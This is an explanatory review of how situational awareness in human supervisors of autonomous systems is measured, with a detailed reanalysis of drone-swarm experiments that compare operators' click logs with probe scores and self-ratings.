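# Situational awareness in supervisors of autonomous systems, and what their observation behaviour reveals about it

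## Supervision, situational awareness and the ways of measuring it

Situational awareness (SA) is a person's knowledge of what is happening in a changing situation, what it means for their task and what will probably happen next. United States Air Force crews reportedly used the term before scientists did, for the quality that decided air combat. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, first formally defined it in 1988, and researchers have since studied it in air traffic control, nuclear power plants, medicine, driving and operating robots remotely.

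Much of this work concerns supervisors, people who oversee an autonomous system and intervene when needed. A supervisor's awareness is hard to observe because, for long stretches, the supervisor does little except look at things. Researchers have therefore often used looking as evidence of awareness. They track where the eyes rest, or they use observation actions, which are recorded acts of seeking information without commanding the system, such as a click that opens a robot's status. These records are a proxy for awareness, which nobody can measure directly. Their accuracy depends on how often supervisors look at information without taking it in, or know it without having looked.

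### Supervisory control and the out-of-the-loop problem

Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008), in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, quote a definition of supervisory control in which one or more people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer controls the process through its own sensors and effectors. The computer runs an inner loop, in which it senses the state of the process, acts, senses the result and corrects. At the same time, the person runs an outer loop, reading the displays and adjusting what the computer is doing or taking back manual control.

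A person who controls a process by hand learns its state by doing the work. To make each correction, they read the present state and predict the response, and the response shows whether they were right. Automation removes the corrections, and with them this regular test of the person's understanding. The person is left to monitor the system, which people do poorly over long uneventful periods, and the display may omit information they need to follow the computer's actions. Researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop problem, in which someone who no longer acts loses track of the system and is then slow or mistaken when they have to take over. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes an experiment by Endsley in which operators understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation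 or none.

### Three levels of awareness

Endsley divides situational awareness into perceiving what matters in a situation (level 1), understanding it (level 2) and projecting what will happen next (level 3). Green and colleagues illustrate the levels with an air traffic controller, who oversees aircraft that other people fly. At level 1, the controller knows which aircraft are in the airspace and where they are. At level 2, the controller understands where each one is meant to go and what the weather means for it. At level 3, the controller knows that two of the courses will cross. This knowledge goes out of date as the aircraft move, so the controller has to keep observing the situation.

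Experts can select the few items that matter and infer the rest. This makes them fast, but it can also make them miss discrepancies. An experienced air traffic controller may not notice that an aircraft's type differs from the one on its flight strip, because they expect the two to match.

In *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who had repeatedly worked alongside robots and concluded that the awareness a task requires rises and falls during a mission. When the robot is capable and the terrain easy, the operator can know very little without harming the team's performance. The operator needs to know much more when the environment is difficult or the robot has little autonomy. Their list of faults includes excess awareness, which burdens the operator for no benefit, as well as awareness that is lost,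 late, inaccurate or incomplete. A low number of checks may therefore be appropriate. To judge it too low, a researcher needs a required-check standard, which is derived from the task and specifies what the operator needed to look at and when.

### Asking the supervisor

The most direct way to find out what supervisors know is to ask them. An SA probe is a question about the current or future situation that the researcher can score as right or wrong. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, the experimenter stops a simulation at random moments, blanks the displays and asks the operator a set of probes. The experimenter might ask a drone supervisor which drone has the least fuel, which can no longer reach its target, and which two will come too close to each other. The experimenter then compares the answers with the true state of the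 simulation. Because the probes cover all three levels of SA, the scores can show both that a supervisor's awareness failed and at which level.

SAGAT has several drawbacks. It is used almost entirely in simulators because nobody can freeze a real flight. Researchers must first work out what the operator needs to know, usually by interviewing experts about the job's goals and decisions, and they must repeat this for each new system. The questions can also teach operators what to attend to for the rest of the session. Since the screens are blank during questioning, operators who understood the situation a moment earlier may answer wrongly because they can't recall it.

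The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the displays on and the task running. A signal tells the operator that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when there is time, and the experimenter measures how long a correct answer takes. Operators answer fastest when they have the answer in mind, more slowly when they know where to find it, and most slowly when they have to search for it. Knowing where to look therefore counts as a form of awareness in SPAM, which suits supervisors who rely on their displays. Its weakness is that busy operators also answer slowly, whatever they know. Results are also biased when operators postpone questions until a quiet moment, because the experimenter then measures their awareness mostly when the work is easy.

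Self-ratings are much cheaper. The best known is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire that operators fill in after the task. In its short form they rate three things from 1 to 7: their understanding of the situation (U), the demands on their attention (D) and the attention they had to spare, or supply (S). The score is

SA = U − (D − S).

A hypothetical operator who rates understanding 5, demand 6 and supply 4 has a SART score of 5 − (6 − 4) = 3, on a scale from −5 to 13. If the same operator does an easier version of the task and rates demand 3, with the other two ratings unchanged, the score rises to 5 − (3 − 4) = 6, although the operator reports understanding the situation no better. This illustrates the usual criticism of SART, that it measures workload as much as awareness.

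A deeper problem with any self-rating is that people cannot report what they do not know they have missed. Pina and colleagues cite an experiment by Vidulich and Hughes in which about half the participants rated their awareness by how much information they had attended to, and the other half by how much they thought they had overlooked. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier systematic reviews that covers at least 477 primary studies, reports that most studies comparing SART with probes found no significant correlation between them. Self-ratings may still be worth collecting, because a wrongly confident supervisor poses a danger that an uncertain one does not.

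### Inferring awareness from what the supervisor does

Most experiments already record task performance, which makes it a convenient measure of situational awareness, but skill, strategy, workload and luck also affect it. An expert can get by with a poor picture of the situation, and a novice with a good picture can still choose badly. Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors pooled 678 effects from 77 papers and found a mean correlation of 0.26 between measured awareness and performance, with a plausible range for individual effects from −0.15 to 0.60. At the mean correlation, differences in one account for about 7% of the variation in the other. A later meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), also reported a moderate positive association. An association of this size is useful for theory but too weak for inferring an individual operator's awareness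 from a performance score.

Experimenters can infer awareness from behaviour more reliably by staging an event that demands a response from anyone who has understood it. Pina and colleagues describe a flight simulator study by Midkiff and Hansman in which pilots close to landing overheard radio traffic suggesting that another aircraft was still on the runway. The researchers treated a failure to act as a lack of awareness. Most of the pilots who responded began by asking air traffic control to confirm and did not immediately abandon the landing, so the researchers had to decide in advance which actions would count as a sign of awareness. Such events also have to be rare, or participants begin to watch for them.

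Process measures record how people gather information. They include clicks, speech, eye movements and bodily signals such as heart rate. Their main advantage is that they can be recorded continuously without interrupting the task. Many systems already log every window an operator opens, so experimenters have been able to count, for example, the clicks of people supervising robot swarms. An eye tracker records fixations, the brief pauses of the eyes on one spot, which are usually counted separately for each area of interest on the display. Eye tracking needs special equipment, calibration and a lot of analysis. Heart rate and pupil size also respond to workload, stress and emotion, and these influences are very difficult to separate.

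Some researchers measure situational awareness (SA) as a delay. Senaratne and colleagues describe SA latency, the time between when a robot needs help and when the operator identifies the need. Latency has an advantage over a simple count of the operator's looks because it is based on what the task required.

The agreement between gaze and probe measures is inconsistent. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, one systematic review contained ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it, and four of them found a significant correlation for at least one eye-movement metric. Some of those four results may be due to chance, since such studies often test several metrics, while small samples could have hidden real correlations in the other six. Pina and colleagues recommended eye tracking for learning how operators divide their attention, but advised against using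 it to measure what they know.

### The 2021 comparison of SAGAT and SPAM

Researchers who check clicks and gaze against probes need to know how good the probes are. Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared the two main techniques, SAGAT and SPAM. It measured sensitivity as the share of studies in which a technique detected a difference that theory predicted, for instance between two displays or between novices and experts. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that SAGAT detected the difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that had used it as intended, with proper freezes, separate analysis by level or question, and enough participants. SPAM detected the difference in 64% of studies. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or affected workload, while none of 11 found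 such an effect for SAGAT. Both techniques predicted performance.

These figures favour SAGAT, but the way Endsley counted makes them hard to accept as they stand. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) collected all 241 correlations between awareness and performance reported in 38 of the papers, using the version of Endsley's review published online in 2019. Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were positive and significant or nearly so, which gives a mean of 0.46. With every correlation included, the mean falls to 0.29.

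Endsley had also given a paper full marks for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was significant. If the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, the median in these papers, a single test comes out significant 41% of the time. With three tests, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%. A paper could therefore receive full marks largely because it included more tests.

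Bakdash and colleagues say that the sensitivity scores relied on the same at-least-one rule. That rule may have helped SAGAT in particular, since a technique that yields a separate score for each level or question gives a study more chances to meet it. Eleven studies found no significant disruption from freezing, but this does not prove that freezing is harmless, because most studies in this field are small. Probes remain the best available check on what a supervisor knows, though researchers still dispute their validity, and some dispute the concept of SA itself. Weak agreement between clicks and probe scores may come from faults in either measure.

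### From looking to knowing

For a display to lead to a good decision, the information has to be available, and the supervisor has to look at it, notice the part that matters, understand it in relation to the goal, remember it for as long as it is needed, project it forward and act. A click log or an eye tracker records what the supervisor looks at. SAGAT tests the steps from noticing to projecting, all from memory. SPAM tests much the same steps but lets the person look again. Performance measures capture only the end of the sequence.

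If noticing, understanding, remembering and projecting each succeeded nine times in ten, independently of one another, a look would lead to a correct projection about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The real steps are not independent and nobody knows their true success rates, but because each can fail, even a perfect record of looking would predict awareness imperfectly. This also suggests that looking should predict level 1 awareness better than level 3, which depends on more of these steps.

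An invented example shows how a record of what supervisors check can differ from what they know. Ana and Ben each supervise six survey drones in separate runs of the same scenario. Drone 4 needs 45% of its battery to get home. At 10:10 Ana opens its battery panel, which reads 40%, and closes it while listening to a radio call. A minute later she cannot say what the figure was. Ben last opened the panel at 10:00, when it read 70%. He knows that the drone uses three percentage points a minute, so at 10:10 he works out that it has about 40% left and can no longer return. The logs for 10:10 show a check by Ana and none by Ben, although only Ben knows that the drone cannot get home.

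Ben relied on memory, but he could have got the information in other ways. He might have noticed a colour change on the map in his peripheral vision, or heard a warning tone. If the main screen always showed the battery level, he could have read it without clicking, and an eye tracker would have recorded that look while a click log would not. Click counts therefore depend heavily on the design of the interface. Moving a figure from a pop-up panel to the main screen removes the clicks needed to see it, while awareness may well improve.

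Even the direction of the relation between looking and awareness is uncertain. Pina and colleagues list double-checking as a sign that an operator is confused, and note that a long fixation can mean either that the information is important or that the display presents it badly. Awareness also affects where supervisors look, so one who has grasped that drone 4 is in trouble will look at it more often.

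### What a good proxy must do

A good proxy for awareness has to agree with an independent measure of it. Mission score is not independent if the operator must open certain panels for the mission to succeed, because clicks would then predict the score whether or not the operator understood what the panels contained. Answers to probe questions are better, since a researcher can score them against the true state of the system.

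The agreement also has to hold in two directions, across people and across situations. These can conflict, as another invented example shows:

| Operator | Situation | Checks | Probes answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Calm | 20 | 90% |
| Ana | Busy | 30 | 70% |
| Ben | Calm | 10 | 80% |
| Ben | Busy | 20 | 60% |

Averaged over both situations, Ana checks more than Ben (25 times against 15) and knows more (80% against 70%), so across people, more checking goes with more awareness. But each of them checks more and knows less when the work gets busy, so across situations, more checking goes with less awareness. An employer could use the number of checks to find out which operators tend to be well informed. A program that used it to judge, minute by minute, whether a supervisor had lost track would be wrong, because it would treat Ana's 30 hurried checks as a sign that she was well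 informed.

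## Counting operators' checks on drone swarms and their targets

*Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (Cody, Roundtree and Adams, 2020) reports a drone-swarm experiment that collected checks, SA probes and SART ratings from the same people in the same trials. The experiment was mainly about how a swarm should share decisions with its operator, but the researchers also logged the clicks operators made to look things up, and reported them under the heading of situational awareness. They varied the automation and kept the display the same, so their results offer a test of whether checks and awareness rise and fall together.

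The work grew out of Cody's 2018 doctoral dissertation, *Discrete Consensus Decisions in Human-Collective Teams*, which developed a new decision method for swarms. *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* (2021), a refereed version of the 2020 paper, has the same main findings about decision accuracy.

### Four collectives and three levels of autonomy

Each of the 28 operators supervised four simulated collectives, which are large groups of robots that coordinate through contact between their members. Each collective had 200 drones. Like honeybees looking for a nest, the drones flew out from a hub, found possible sites (called targets) and returned to recruit other drones to them. The collective then had to choose the most valuable target within 500 metres, move its hub there and start choosing again. All four collectives did this at the same time, and the operator's job was to help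 each one pick the best target.

At the start, the targets were 150, 250 or 350 metres from the hub and had values from 0.7 to 1.0. A decision was easy when the best target was the nearest and difficult when it was the furthest away. Distance made a decision difficult because of how the drones recruited one another.

The experiment used three models of collective behaviour. In M1, which follows an existing model of honeybee decisions, a drone is more likely to join a target that has a high value and many supporters. If v is the target's value and n of the collective's N drones support it, the probability of recruitment is

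v × n/N.

Distance does not appear in this formula, but it affects the result. Drones find nearby targets sooner and return from them faster, so drones supporting a nearby target spend more time at the hub recruiting. The swarm can choose a mediocre target close to the hub before the drones supporting a better, distant one have had time to recruit.

M2 corrects this bias in two ways. Drones that return from a nearby target wait before they begin recruiting, which offsets their shorter trip. Supporters of distant targets also recruit more often, in proportion to the distance d. The probability becomes

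(d/d_min) × v × n/N,

where d_min is the shortest distance at which a target can lie. If that is 150 metres, supporters of a target 350 metres away recruit about 2.3 times as often as the M1 formula would have them do.

In M3 the drones find and assess targets but do not recruit. The operator has to build up support for one of the targets and order the move.

Cody and colleagues first ran M1 and M2 without an operator. In difficult decisions, M1 chose the best target 7% of the time and M2 did so 64% of the time. M1 was faster, taking 2.5 minutes per decision compared with 4.8 for M2. An operator therefore had to correct M1 when the best target was far away, but could leave M2 alone much of the time. Under M3, the operator had to make every decision.

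Operators had three commands. "Investigate" switched ten uncommitted drones, 5% of the collective, to supporting a target, and operators could repeat it to add more. "Abandon" made the collective drop a target. "Decide" ended the deliberation and sent the collective to a target, but only if at least 30% of its drones already supported that target. To give a command, the operator chose it from a menu, selected a collective and a target, and pressed a commit button.

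Every operator trained on each model for five minutes, then completed a trial of about twenty minutes with it. Half began with M1 and half with M2, but everyone did M3 last. The analysis covers twelve decisions by each operator with each model, or 336 decisions per model.

The experimenters asked a probe question about once a minute. They might ask which collective was investigating a certain target (level 1), which target was best for Collective III (level 2), or which collective would make the next decision (level 3). The simulation kept running, so operators could consult the display before they answered.

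### Which clicks counted as observation

Cody and colleagues counted any operator action unrelated to a command as an observation action. A left-click on a hub was a collective observation, and a left-click on a target was a target observation, provided the click was not part of a command. A collective observation highlighted the targets within that collective's range, outlining those with support in white and those without in yellow.

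Target observations are an odd measure because they counted left-clicks, which selected a target for a command but showed no information about it. To see how much support each collective was giving a target, the operator had to right-click on it, which did not count as a target observation.

Roundtree, Cody and colleagues reanalysed the M2 and M3 trials in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) to compare this display with another. They describe target observations as "extra clicks that did not contribute to the task". They suggest that some of these clicks came from a clumsy interface, because operators who wanted to repeat a command had to select the target again and may have lost track of whether they had done so. A target observation could therefore reflect either interest in a site or a slip in giving a command.

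The measures also missed many of the operators' checks. Each target's icon showed its value in green and its support in blue, and each hub's icon showed roughly how many drones were uncommitted, in favour of a target, committed to one or already moving. Operators could read all of this without clicking, and no eye tracker recorded when they did. Clicking on a hub to begin a command highlighted the same targets as a collective observation, but the measures counted the click as part of the command. Right-clicking on a hub opened a window with the number of drones in each state, which was probably the most thorough way to check a collective. The log did not record which collective's window an operator had opened or closed, so the researchers could not match these checks to decisions.

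### What the percentages measure

The figures below show observations, success and decision time. Success means the collective moved to the most valuable target in its range.

| | M1 (fast, biased) | M2 (bias corrected) | M3 (operator decides) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective observations, all decisions | 78% | 86% | 90% |
| Easy | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Difficult | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Target observations, all decisions | 21% | 23% | 41% |
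| Easy | 11% | 21% | 41% |
| Difficult | 33% | 24% | 41% |
| Success, all decisions | 79% | 88% | 93% |
| Easy | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| Difficult | 56% | 81% | 88% |
| Mean decision time, all decisions | 3.0 min | 4.0 min | 5.3 min |
| Easy | 2.1 min | 3.4 min | 4.7 min |
| Difficult | 4.2 min | 4.7 min | 6.2 min |

Operators made both kinds of observation most often under M3. The differences between models were statistically significant overall and in easy decisions, but in difficult decisions only for target observations.

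It is less clear what these are percentages of. Cody and colleagues describe them as the ratio of observation actions to all actions in a decision. That cannot be right, because the two figures add up to 131% under M3, and separate shares of one total cannot exceed 100%. Roundtree and colleagues describe the same figures as the share of left-clicks on hubs that were collective observations, and the share of left-clicks on targets that were target observations. Those shares have different totals, so their sum can exceed 100%, but this description does not fit the standard deviations.

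The reported standard deviations show that every decision must have scored either 0 or 100%. They are as large as the averages allow, and percentages with a given average are most spread out when each is either 0 or 100. A yes-or-no variable with a share p of yeses has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). For collective observations under M1, this gives √(0.78 × 0.22) ≈ 0.41, and the paper reports 41.5%. All six overall figures match the formula, to the second decimal place when calculated from exact counts, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

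A score of 100 most likely means that the operator made at least one observation during the decision. On this reading, operators made a collective observation in 262 of the 336 decisions under M1, 289 under M2 and 303 under M3. They made a target observation in 69, 76 and 138 respectively. The score cannot mean that all the operator's actions were observations, because every decision under M3 included at least one command. Nor can it mean that all the clicks on a hub were observations, because giving a command also involved selecting the hub.

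The measure scores an operator who clicked on a hub once the same as one who clicked on it twenty times. Cody and colleagues write that operators "needed to take many more observation actions" with M3, but the figures show only that more decisions contained at least one. At least 93% of difficult decisions contained a collective observation under every model, so the measure can show little difference between models for those decisions.

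It also favours long decisions, which give the operator more time to make at least one check. Under M1, difficult decisions took twice as long as easy ones. Operators made at least one collective observation in 66% of easy decisions and 94% of difficult ones. If they had checked at the same rate in both, the extra time alone would have raised the figure to about 88% (1 − 0.34²), so most of the rise may be due to time. For target observations, the same calculation predicts a rise from 11% to 21%. The actual figure was 33%, which suggests that operators clicked on targets at a higher rate when the decision was difficult.

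The comparison between M2 and M3 has the same problem. Decisions under M3 took about 1.34 times as long as those under M2. At the M2 rate of checking, about 93% of M3 decisions would include a collective observation, slightly more than the 90% that did, and about 29% would include a target observation, well below the actual 41%. These estimates are rough because they assume a steady rate of checking and decisions of equal length. Still, they suggest that M3 operators did not check their collectives at a higher rate than M2 operators, and that only the increase in target observations needs another explanation.

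### Observation and awareness

The probes and SART give two independent measures with which to compare these figures.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 probes (perception) | 86% | 92% | 94% |
| Level 2 probes (understanding) | 87% | 88% | 91% |
| Level 3 probes (projection) | 79% | 90% | 77% |
| All probes | 85% | 90% | 87% |
| SART score | 6.0 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| SART, understanding only | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

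Operators who observed more often did not have better level 3 awareness, the ability to predict what would happen next. They made observations in the largest share of decisions under M3, but their predictions were worst there. Their predictions were best under M2, where the share was in the middle. A manager who judged awareness by the click log would therefore have wrongly ranked level 3 awareness highest under M3.

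At levels 1 and 2, the scores do rise in the same order as the observations, as one would expect if looking helps people perceive a situation more than it helps them predict it. But three models provide very little evidence, since two unrelated measures would put them in the same order one time in six. The differences at these levels were also small, and the researchers report a significant difference between models only at level 3.

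Even the level 3 result is based on few questions. Cody and colleagues describe three level 3 questions per model, but M3's score of 76.79% corresponds to 86 correct answers out of 112, or four questions per operator. The median of 75% and minimum of 50% are also possible with four questions but not with three. The 13-percentage-point gap between M2 and M3 therefore amounts to about half a question per operator, and the questions may not have been equally hard under each model. The difference was still statistically significant (p = 0.02), and Roundtree and colleagues found it again when they compared M2 and M3 directly.

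SART did not detect it, as neither the total score nor any of its three parts differed significantly between the models. Operators rated their understanding at an average of 6.1 out of 7 under both M2 and M3. When they ranked the models at the end of the experiment, all 28 put M3 first for ease of comprehension. These rankings may be unreliable, because they are suspiciously regular. On each of the three questions, every operator gave M3 the same rank, and exactly half ranked M1 above M2. If the rankings are accurate, operators felt they understood M3 best even though they were worst at predicting its future.

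Cody and colleagues did not correlate observations with probe scores, so their study cannot show whether the operators who checked more also knew more. They could not sort the probes into easy and difficult decisions, because each operator had several decisions under way at once. They could still have tested whether operators who made checks in a larger share of their decisions scored higher on the probes. The paper shows only how two averages changed from one model to the next, and the relation across individual operators could differ, as it did in the example of Ana and Ben.

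### Why M3 operators clicked more and predicted less

Under M3, the collective did not recruit for itself, so the operator had to gather support for a target ten drones at a time. If no drones already supported the target, the operator needed six "investigate" commands to reach the 60 drones required for a "decide" command. Roundtree and colleagues report an average of 4.7 "investigate" commands per decision under M3 and 1.8 under M2. Counting all three commands, operators gave about 5.9 per decision under M3 and 2.4 under M2.

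Operators who give more commands click on targets more often, so there are more chances for a stray click to count as an observation. The right-clicks, which opened information, support this explanation. Operators right-clicked on targets about as often under M2 (3.09 times per decision) as under M3 (3.04), while clicks that only selected a target became much more common.

Right-clicks are also a limited measure of checking, since one right-click opens a window and another closes it. The window for the target that the collective eventually chose was open for 31% of the decision time under M2 and 44% under M3. M3 operators may therefore have read more about that target without opening windows more often, or they may just have left its window open.

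The order of the trials is another difficulty, because operators reached M3 after two trials of learning the task and the display. Cody and colleagues expected this practice to help, and it may have contributed to the high success rate and low reported workload under M3. It could also have changed how operators clicked, in either direction. Practice is a poor explanation for the low level 3 score, which it should have raised. Tiredness at the end of a long session might have lowered that score, but the level 1 and level 2 scores were highest under M3, so tiredness would have had to affect only prediction.

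Cody and colleagues suggest that M3 required so much control that it preoccupied operators, while M1 may have overloaded them because the collectives changed so quickly. They suggest that under M2, operators had either more opportunity or a better ability to answer the level 3 questions. This reading is sensible and fits both the number of commands and the finding by Roundtree and colleagues that operators were in the middle of an action at 67% of probes under M3 and 47% under M2.

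Some of the evidence goes against the idea that operators were too busy under M3 to think ahead. They reported less mental demand and less time pressure under M3 than under either of the other models. Roundtree and colleagues attribute this partly to practice, and partly to M3 collectives never going ahead with a decision of their own, so that operators did not have to hurry to influence them. They also found no correlation, under M3 with this display, between being interrupted by a probe and answering it wrongly. With the other display, however, M3 operators interrupted in the middle of an action tended to do worse on level 3 questions (a correlation of −0.33).

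Another possibility is that the future was harder to predict under M3. An M2 collective tended to move towards the most valuable target, as operators expected, and Roundtree and colleagues think this may have made its behaviour easier to forecast. Under M3, the answer to a question such as "Which collective will decide next?" depended on what the operator did in the following minutes. Operators who dealt with each collective as it needed attention may have had no plan to base an answer on.

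M3 operators may also have had less need to predict what a collective would do. They could wait, look at the values and the level of support, and then decide, whereas M1 operators had to see that a collective was about to settle on a poor target in time to stop it. If so, the M3 operators' low score at level 3 reflects a task that required less prediction, which would agree with Senaratne and colleagues' conclusion that the awareness a person needs depends on what the robot can do. It would also explain why M3 operators had both the lowest level 3 score and the highest success rate.

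The experiment does not show which of these explanations is right, because the amount of control, the length of the decisions and the position in the session all changed together when operators moved to M3. It also had no standard for how often an operator needed to click on a hub under each model, so it is impossible to tell whether 78% under M1 was too low or 90% under M3 was more than enough.

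Cody and colleagues describe observations as something M3 required of operators, and do not treat clicks as a measure of what operators knew. They rely on the probe scores to conclude that the display was good enough to keep operators aware of the situation. That conclusion is reasonable for levels 1 and 2, where scores were between 86% and 94% under every model.

### Checks, commands and success

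Observations correlated only weakly with the success of each decision. For collective observations, the correlation was −0.12 under both M1 and M2. For target observations, it was 0.14 under M3 and 0.16 in M3's difficult decisions. If the observation scores are yes-or-no values, decisions with a collective observation succeeded 11 or 12 percentage points less often than decisions without one under M1 and M2, and decisions with a target observation succeeded about 7 points more often under M3.

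The negative correlation under M1 probably reflects the difficulty of the decisions rather than any effect of checking. Difficult decisions contained a collective observation more often than easy ones (94% against 66%) and succeeded less often (56% against 95%). Even if checking made no difference within either group, pooling the two would produce a correlation of about −0.16, slightly stronger than the one the researchers found.

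Difficulty explains much less under M2, where the same calculation gives about −0.04. Operators may have clicked on a collective because they saw something going wrong, which sometimes ended in failure anyway. The result may also be due to chance. Two kinds of observation, three models and three groupings of decisions (all, easy and difficult) give 18 possible correlations, of which the paper reports these four as significant, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. The tests also treated the 336 decisions under each model as independent, although they came from only 28 people, which tends to make p-values too small.

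Commands predicted success far better than checks did, at least under M1. In difficult decisions, the rate of "investigate" commands correlated with success at 0.62. M1 collectives chose the best target in 56% of difficult decisions with an operator's help, compared with 7% on their own. To help, operators had to notice that a collective was settling on a mediocre target nearby, know of a better one, and gather support for it in time. Their actions are therefore indirect evidence that they understood the situation.

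The relation did not hold for the other models. The correlation between "investigate" commands and success was 0.11 across all decisions under M2 and −0.19 in difficult decisions under M3. An M2 collective usually found the best target with little help, so extra commands made little difference. Under M3, every operator had to give commands whether or not they understood the situation, and a large number of commands could mean that the decision was going badly.

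## Checks made just before and during awareness questions

Cody and colleagues counted checks over whole decisions, so they could not match an operator's clicks with any particular answer. In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) instead counted clicks in the seconds around each SA probe and tested whether the counts predicted a correct answer. They mainly wanted to compare two displays for supervising the drone swarms, so their results also show whether click counts reveal a large difference in awareness.

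### Two displays for the same task

The first display showed all 800 drones on the map, coloured yellow if they were uncommitted, green if they favoured a target and blue if they were committed or moving. Drones flying between a hub and a target formed visible streams, so operators could see support building without opening anything. The second display, from Cody's experiment, showed each collective as a single symbol instead of showing individual drones. Both displays offered the same commands and pop-up windows.

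The analysis covers 28 operators with each display, all supervising M2, the model that corrects the bias towards nearby targets. The operators with the single-symbol display were those from Cody's experiment. For the other display, Roundtree and colleagues recruited 33 new people and excluded five of them, four because the software failed and one because the procedure varied.

| | Every drone shown | One symbol per collective |
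|---|---|---|
| All probes correct | 65% | 90% |
| Level 1 (perception) | 59% | 92% |
| Level 2 (understanding) | 72% | 88% |
| Level 3 (projection) | 65% | 90% |
| SART score | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Decisions that chose the best target | 75% | 88% |

All of these differences were statistically significant, and this time the SART results agreed with the probe results. It is uncertain how much of the gap was due to the display, because the two groups differed in other ways. The single-symbol group took part at Vanderbilt University and the other group at Oregon State University, with different software and screens. Half of the Vanderbilt operators had already completed a trial with M1 when they began M2, while everyone at Oregon State began with M2. The Oregon State group had slightly higher average scores for video-game skill and spatial reasoning, which should have helped them if they had any effect.

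Some wrong answers may also have had little to do with awareness. Collectives had Roman numerals and targets had ordinary numbers, and operators who saw every drone often confused the two. An operator who knew the state of Target 3 could therefore give a wrong answer by describing Collective III instead.

These differences make it hard to judge the displays, but they matter less for the link between clicks and answers, which the researchers calculated separately for each group.

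### Click counts and correct answers

Each trial had twelve probes. The first in each half came 50 seconds in, and the others followed at one-minute intervals. Roundtree and colleagues counted clicks in the 15 seconds before a probe, while it was being asked, and while the operator was answering. They counted left-clicks on collectives, which highlighted the targets in range, and right-clicks on targets, which opened or closed a window showing each collective's support for that target.

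| Average clicks per probe | Every drone shown | One symbol per collective |
|---|---|---|
| Left-clicks on collectives, 15 seconds before | 1.64 | 1.95 |
| While asked | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| While answering | 1.68 | 1.52 |
| Right-clicks on targets, 15 seconds before | 1.68 | 1.52 |
| While asked | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| While answering | 1.07 | 0.99 |

For the display with every drone, three of the paper's overall averages conflict with its averages for the three SA levels. An overall average must lie between the lowest and highest averages for the levels, but the paper reports 0.49 left-clicks overall while a question was asked and between 0.30 and 0.42 for the separate levels. The overall averages for left-clicks and right-clicks while answering have the same problem. Weighting the levels by their number of questions gives overall averages of about 0.35 left-clicks while a question was asked, and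 1.34 left-clicks and 1.25 right-clicks while answering. The counts for the 15 seconds before a probe are consistent, so they are the most reliable.

In those 15 seconds, operators with the single-symbol display made 19% more left-clicks on collectives than the other group and 10% fewer right-clicks on targets, though the difference in right-clicks was not significant. The other group gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Someone with only the click log would have had little reason to suspect that one group knew so much less.

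The researchers then correlated the number of clicks before or during each probe with whether the answer was right. Left-clicks on collectives did not correlate with accuracy on either display, at any level of awareness or in any of the three periods. Right-clicks on targets correlated with accuracy only when operators could see every drone, and only in the 15 seconds before the probe. The correlation was 0.17 for all questions and 0.37 for level 2 questions.

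A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation in accuracy. Two kinds of click, three periods, two displays and four groupings of questions (all questions together, and each of the three levels) give 48 correlations, of which about two would be significant by chance. The correlation of 0.37 survives a correction for 48 tests, but the one of 0.17 does not. However, this calculation treats each answer as independent, although each operator gave about a dozen.

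Operators also differed widely in how much they clicked. With every drone shown, right-clicks on targets in a trial ranged from 4 for one operator to 352 for another. The correlation could therefore mean that a click helped an operator answer the next question, or only that operators who clicked a lot were better informed in general. Comparing each operator's right and wrong answers would separate these explanations, but the paper does not report this.

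### Did more clicks help, or fewer?

Roundtree and colleagues give two opposite accounts of this result. In their results section, they report positive coefficients, which means operators answered more accurately after more right-clicks. In their discussion, they write that "fewer target right-clicks" before a probe supported higher accuracy. In the results section, they also describe both coefficients as applying to all questions, although their discussion indicates that one belongs to level 2.

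The paper later appeared in a journal as Roundtree, Cody, Leaf and colleagues (2021), *Human-collective visualization transparency*. Its abstract does not mention clicks, but in the follow-up, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, Roundtree and colleagues repeat both positive coefficients, assign the 0.37 to level 2, and conclude that operators who right-clicked more understood better. "Fewer" was therefore probably a mistake.

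The questions themselves also make a positive correlation likely. In a typical level 2 probe, operators had to say which collective had achieved majority support for Target 7, and the window for Target 7 showed each collective's support as a percentage. Thirteen of the 24 questions that operators answered over two trials relied on these target windows. Since the display stayed visible, an operator who had just opened the right window could read the answer from it. In that case, the click predicted accuracy because it put the answer on the screen, whether or not the operator knew the answer when the question came.

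The correlation did not appear on the single-symbol display, although operators depended on the windows even more there. One likely reason is that they gave only about 13 wrong answers to 112 level 2 questions, compared with 31 in the other group, which left little variation in accuracy for clicks to predict. They may also have opened the windows earlier and left them open.

### What the log left out

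The counts around the probes included left-clicks that began a command, which Cody and colleagues had left out of their collective observations. In the follow-up, operators with the single-symbol display were in the middle of an action at 47% of M2 probes, compared with 13% for those who saw every drone. Many of the first group's extra left-clicks may therefore have belonged to unfinished commands.

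Right-clicks were ambiguous in a different way, because the same click could open or close a window. An operator who closed two windows before a probe got the same score as one who opened two, despite having removed information from the screen rather than added it. An operator who opened a window, read it and closed it also scored two. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have had to reconstruct which windows were open at each moment.

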